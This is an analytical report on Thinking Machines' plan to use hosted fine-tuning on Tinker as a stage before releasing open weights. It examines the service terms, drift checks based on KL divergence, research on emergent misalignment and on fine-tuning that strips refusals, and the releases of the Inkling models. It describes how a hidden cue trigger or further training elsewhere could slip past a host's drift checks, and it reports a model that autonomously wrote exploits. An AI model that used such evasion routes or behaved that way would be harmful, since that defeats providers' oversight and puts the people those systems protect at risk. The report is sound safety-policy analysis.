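| Repair after training | Provider runs it before release | Host could run it before serving or releasing a checkpoint |
| Monitoring of activations | During and after training | The same, until the customer downloads the weights |
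| Limit on drift | Provider tests the finished model | Host could test any checkpoint before serving or releasing it |

The first and third measures would be awkward on Tinker, where customers rely on the exact gradient of the loss they asked for. A hidden KL term or a few extra examples would spoil a researcher's experiment. In practice, a provider can use these measures only if it controls the training loop or the customer agrees to them.

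Repair after training is easier to fit in, and it can take few examples. Wang and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned from insecure code on about 120 examples of secure code, and misaligned answers fell to 0.1 percent. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, so the provider may not need data from the customer's own subject. However, Dubiński and colleagues trained similar models on up to 10,000 helpful examples and could still bring out misaligned behavior with prompts that resembled the original training data.

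A limit on drift would interfere least with training. The host could refuse to serve a checkpoint, or to let the customer download it, if the model had moved too far from the original. This is a possibility, and none of these studies reports a provider that does it. It could work in four steps:

1. The original model answers a fixed set of the host's own prompts.
2. The host computes the probability of each answer under the original model and under the customer's checkpoint.
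3. It averages log(original probability / checkpoint probability) over the answers, which estimates the KL divergence.
4. If the average exceeds a threshold, the host withholds the checkpoint or sends it for review.

*RL's Razor* gives some support for measuring drift this way. Measured on the new task, this version of KL divergence explained 71 percent of the variation in how much the language models had forgotten. In a small image recognition experiment it explained 96 percent, while the size of the change in the weights explained at most 58 percent. For safety, the host would do better to measure KL divergence on general prompts of its own than on the customer's task. Training on a narrow task like Faroese should change the answers to everyday questions only slightly, and emergent misalignment shows up in those answers.

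The check would miss a model that misbehaves only in response to a cue, such as the fishing trip, that the host's prompts don't contain. A customer could also download a checkpoint that barely passes and continue training it elsewhere. Kaczér and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Soligo and colleagues in which a KL penalty kept misalignment from spreading beyond the training subject, but a small amount of further training without the penalty caused it to spread.

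## Thinking Machines' plan for hosted fine-tuning as a step before open weights

On July 31, 2026, after publishing the weights of its first two Inkling models, Thinking Machines proposed letting customers fine-tune a new model on Tinker before anyone can download it. The company wants to use this period to make its releases safer, since a provider can test, repair or withhold a fine-tuned model only while the weights are on its own machines. How much safety this adds depends on how closely the company monitors what customers train, and it has disclosed little about that.

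### The case for a middle stage

Thinking Machines Lab argues in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that open-weight models let people adapt AI to their own work and inspect the choices its developers made. Without such models, the skills needed to train and run AI could end up in a few laboratories. But a developer can't take back weights after publishing them, and criminals can download them too. The paper's main example is hacking. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser, and had written working attacks without human guidance. Defenders could use an open model with these skills to fix vulnerabilities, but attackers could use it to exploit those not yet fixed. Thinking Machines considers the net effect uncertain and concludes that releasing weights indiscriminately isn't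 safe.

Its alternative is to widen access in stages. With inference access, users can only send prompts to a finished model and receive its answers. A fine-tuning service like Tinker comes between inference access and open weights:

| Stage | What users can do | What the provider can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Limited inference access | Send prompts, if the provider has admitted them | Choose the users, monitor them and cut them off |
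| General inference access | Send prompts | Monitor users and cut them off |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Also train the model with their own data, losses and loops | Monitor use, maintain guardrails and revoke access |
| Open weights | Run, inspect and change the model on any machine | Nothing about copies that people have downloaded |

The company concedes that misuse can go further with a fine-tuning service than with inference alone. It cites Che and colleagues (2025), who needed at most 16 steps of fine-tuning to undo leading methods for removing harmful knowledge from a model. It still considers hosted fine-tuning less risky than releasing the weights, because the provider keeps the three powers in the table. It also believes hosted fine-tuning gives customers most of the benefits of openness.

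Thinking Machines would give people more and more access to the same model, and it wants each stage to make the next one safer. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 was different, because it published larger and larger versions of the model over about nine months. Early inference access would give defenders time to repair their systems, which Anthropic also did by offering Mythos Preview to a small group of trusted organizations first. Vetted defenders could then fine-tune the model into security tools, and vetted safety researchers could study its internals. Monitored public access would show how people misuse the model before releasing the weights removes the controls. The company could also stop at any stage without releasing the weights.

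Thinking Machines hasn't decided what evidence would justify moving to the next stage, or how to measure whether society is ready for it. In July it promised a more detailed framework with access criteria and conditions for stopping. Until those rules exist, outsiders can't check whether a release followed them.

Of the three powers, "guardrails" has the least clear practical meaning. Thinking Machines warns that developers can't rely on refusals to protect an open-weight model, because users can train the model to stop refusing. Customers can do the same on Tinker, so any lasting guardrail has to work outside the model, for example by filtering prompts, answers or training examples. The company doesn't describe such filters in its plan.

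Thinking Machines is also studying whether developers can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. Early experiments suggest that removing documents about biological and other weapons lowers a model's dangerous abilities without affecting unrelated ones. A customer who had the missing documents could try to restore that knowledge by fine-tuning the model on them. The company could notice this on Tinker, where the documents would pass through its servers, but not if the customer trained a downloaded copy elsewhere.

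### A right to monitor, but no duty

Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026), still current in September, date from January 10, more than six months before the company published its plan. They give the company "the right (but not the obligation) to monitor" customers' use and content, by automated or manual review. This means customers have already agreed to the kind of audit that Egler and colleagues tested, but the company hasn't committed to conducting such audits.

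The terms also limit what the company can learn from customers' runs. It promises not to use their content to develop or improve its technologies, including by training models on it. Content is defined as every input to the service, so it probably includes the advantage values as well as the text. Thinking Machines could apparently scan a run with an existing classifier, but training a better misuse classifier on many customers' runs would be hard to reconcile with the promise. This protects customers' privacy but makes the hosted stage less useful for learning about misuse. The company also keeps content only as long as necessary to provide the service and comply with the law, so the data may be gone by the time someone reports a harmful model.

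Thinking Machines has much broader powers to intervene. It can suspend a customer immediately if it reasonably determines that their use breaks the rules, creates a security risk or could expose the company or others to liability. Another clause lets it limit or end access at any time without notice. Customers normally have 30 days after a contract ends to export their content and trained weights, but not if the company ended the contract because they broke the rules. The company can therefore keep a harmful checkpoint from the customer who trained it if it acts before they download it.

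Customers also need the company's permission to download anything. The terms allow the company to offer downloads of certain open models and of customers' modified versions, but exclude its own models unless it agrees in writing. Taken literally, the permission covers only models that existed on January 10, 2026, which would exclude Kimi K3.1 Pro and other recent additions. The company probably didn't intend this. Large customers may have different rights, because a separate enterprise agreement overrides the public terms.

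The acceptable-use policy attached to the *Service Terms of Use* is mostly a standard list for an online service. Customers may not use Tinker for fraud, to promote hatred or violence, to build competing products, or for anything that Thinking Machines considers harmful or objectionable "in our sole discretion". They also may not upload legally protected health information. The policy doesn't mention biological weapons or training a model to stop refusing harmful requests. The company could use the general clause against either, but customers can't tell in advance where it would draw the line, for example between a safety researcher and a criminal who both want a model that never refuses.

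A second policy, Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), is much more specific. The company published it on July 15 together with Inkling, its first open-weight model. Users may not help anyone create weapons with mass-casualty potential, build cyberweapons or attack critical infrastructure. They also may not remove Inkling's safeguards to do anything else the policy prohibits. Customers who train Inkling on Tinker have to follow both policies. A customer who trains a Qwen model there is subject to the first policy and to whatever terms Qwen's developer has set.

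Only the model policy applies to people who run Inkling on their own machines, and it gives Thinking Machines no way to monitor them or cut them off. Some may never see the policy. An independent copy of the weights, *Inkling* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, comes with the permissive Apache 2.0 license, and its operator adds no acceptable-use restrictions.

### From vetting to open sign-up

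Thinking Machines launched Tinker in October 2025. Chief executive Mira Murati told WIRED that it would make frontier capabilities "much more accessible to all people", as excerpted in Slashdot's *Mira Murati's Stealth AI Lab Launches Its First Product*. At the time, the company vetted every applicant. John Schulman, one of the researchers behind the auditing agent, told WIRED that automated systems for preventing misuse would come later.

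Thinking Machines seems to have ended its vetting before automated misuse screening was in place. It announced no replacement when it opened Tinker to everyone in December 2025, and the privacy and security section of the October 2026 anniversary post doesn't mention automated misuse screening either.

The company may have such a system and keep it quiet, since details could help people evade it. But OpenAI named the 13 categories it tested without revealing its prompts or thresholds, so partial disclosure is possible. One piece of indirect evidence is a training run that Huang and colleagues completed on Tinker without being stopped, in which a harmful reward undid a model's safety training. However, this was a single research project, and the company might have recognized it as research.

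In August 2026, Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered up to $50,000 in Tinker credits for safety research on open-weight models. At November's prices, that would pay for 125 billion training tokens on gpt-oss-20B or about 1.6 billion on Kimi K3.1 Pro. Researchers who study how models go wrong often have to train harmful ones, and their text and advantages would look much like those of a malicious customer. A filter that blocked every suspicious run would also block researchers the company is funding. To tell the two apart, the company would need to know who the customer is and what they intend, which vetting could establish.

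The security features that Thinking Machines sells to businesses protect customers from outsiders and careless employees. Administrators can use the audit log to review activity in their own organization, for example after someone steals an access key, and private network connections keep a customer's traffic off the public internet. Thinking Machines can offer these features without looking for harmful training, but it could still look, because the prompts, answers and advantages arrive on its servers. Banks and other security-conscious companies that want such features may also object if the host reads their data, so Thinking Machines has a commercial reason to monitor lightly.

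### How the Inkling models were released

Thinking Machines had announced four Inkling models by late November 2026:

| Model | Total parameters | Announced | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 975 billion | July 15 | Published the same day |
| Inkling-Small | 276 billion | Previewed July 15 | Published July 30 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 594 billion | November 5 | Planned for the following week |
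| Inkling 2 Mini | 26 billion | November 20 | Available at launch |

Thinking Machines released the full weights of its first model, Inkling, at launch, without a hosted stage first (Thinking Machines Lab, *Inkling*, 2026). It held back Inkling-Small's weights until it had finished testing them (Willison, in *Inkling*, 2026) and published them two weeks later with *Introducing Inkling-Small* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026). The company published its staged-release plan the next day, so neither release is evidence of how well the plan works.

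Four outside organizations tested the first generation of models before release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI examined how the models treated vulnerable users, including people at risk of suicide. FAR.AI tested the models' knowledge of hacking and of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. According to Thinking Machines Lab, the testers found no capabilities that would add meaningfully to the risk from existing open-weight models. Where the tests concerned safeguards, the lab says, the testers found them no weaker than those of existing models.

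In the test most relevant to Tinker, the company also fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and measured what they could do in weapons-related subjects and hacking. The fine-tuned versions remained comparable to other open-weight models. This test covers a customer who wants to remove the refusals, but a customer with a reward loop could also train the model to get better at the dangerous task itself, for instance by rewarding attacks that work. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI did something similar with gpt-oss in 2025. Thinking Machines cites their study but doesn't report a comparable experiment with Inkling.

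Its conclusion is also only comparative. If every developer releases a model slightly more capable than the best open one, each can truthfully report a small additional risk while the total keeps growing. Thinking Machines partly recognizes this, writing that staying behind the most dangerous models is not sufficient and that it also considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use. But it gives no test scores in the plan, and Willison found the model card, which describes Inkling and its testing, much shorter than those of other American AI companies.

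Thinking Machines Lab first applied the plan to Inkling 2 Small. In *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), the company announced that customers could immediately sample from the model and fine-tune it on Tinker, while the weights stayed closed. It intended to publish the weights the following week, once outside organizations had finished their safety tests. Customers would not be able to download their own checkpoints until then.

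Every Tinker customer could therefore fine-tune the model before the outside testers had finished. In July, the company had described giving fine-tuning access to vetted defenders and had acknowledged that such access allows more misuse than inference does. Some people had used the model even earlier, when the company tested the coding ability of early versions on the coding tool OpenCode under the name Fledge-Alpha.

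The company might reply that Inkling 2 Small was not dangerous enough to need more caution. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) gave it 31 on a general ability index, up from 13 for Inkling-Small. With public weights, it would be the highest-scoring open model from outside China, but people could already download stronger Chinese models. That is a reasonable defense of this release, but it also means the release tells us little about how the plan would work for a model more dangerous than anything already available.

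A week is too short for defenders to build much with a new model. But the arrangement gave Thinking Machines control it never had over Inkling. Customers couldn't download checkpoints, and even a leaked LoRA adapter is of little use without the original weights. If the testers had found a serious problem, the company could have withdrawn the model and every fine-tuned version of it.

Once the weights are public, customers can download their checkpoints, including any harmful ones they trained during the closed week. Thinking Machines could review the checkpoints before unlocking them, but its announcement doesn't mention doing so.

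It is unclear whether the company published the Inkling 2 Small weights on schedule. A post on the Korean PyTorch forum, *Thinking Machines Lab, 활성 17B의 2세대 모델 Inkling 2 Small을 Tinker에 먼저* (2026), reported that they were not on Hugging Face on November 7. On November 20, Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini, Cutting-edge Performance for your Local Setup* (2026) introduced a much smaller model that people can run on their own machines. The company was still publishing second-generation weights, which makes it more likely that it also released Inkling 2 Small but doesn't confirm it.

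### Models that anyone can already download

Most of the models on Tinker come from other developers, who have already published the weights, so hosted fine-tuning of these models comes after their release. Anyone Thinking Machines turns away can download the original model and train it elsewhere, and customers can download the model they trained and use it where Thinking Machines can't monitor it.

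Tinker may even increase misuse of models whose weights are public anyway, because it makes fine-tuning them easier for malicious and honest customers alike. To offset this, monitoring would have to prevent at least as much harm as the added convenience makes possible. Outsiders can't judge whether it does, because Thinking Machines doesn't publish how many runs it has reviewed or stopped.

There is a good reply to this objection, which is that the weights are not enough to train a large model. The table shows how many GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory someone would need just to hold each model, at two bytes per parameter:

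| Model | Memory for the weights | GPUs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Mini | 52 GB | 1 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 1.2 TB | 15 |
| Inkling | 2 TB | 25 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 5.6 TB | 70 |

Training needs additional memory, but compressing the weights to half a byte per parameter would cut these numbers to about a quarter. Either way, one person with a single GPU can't train Kimi K3.1 Pro, and setting up a cluster that can takes money and expertise, so a refusal by Thinking Machines to train it is a real obstacle. A refusal matters much less for a model the size of Inkling 2 Mini, because a rented GPU and free software may be enough to train it.

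A refusal from one host is less of an obstacle if another, such as Fireworks AI, accepts the customer. NVIDIA's *Inkling* page shows that other companies serve Thinking Machines' model, though serving a model is easier than training it. Thinking Machines' plan doesn't include a way for hosts to warn one another about customers they have refused. Without such warnings, someone could keep applying until a host accepted them.

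A provider has the most control over a hosted model when no one else has the weights. Thinking Machines may soon have such a model, since Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported in July that the company was already training more powerful successors to Inkling. Its plan allows it to keep a successor's weights closed and still sell fine-tuning if the model proves too dangerous to release. Customers could then train away the model's refusals, and the main remaining protection would be monitoring, which Thinking Machines has the right to do but has not described.
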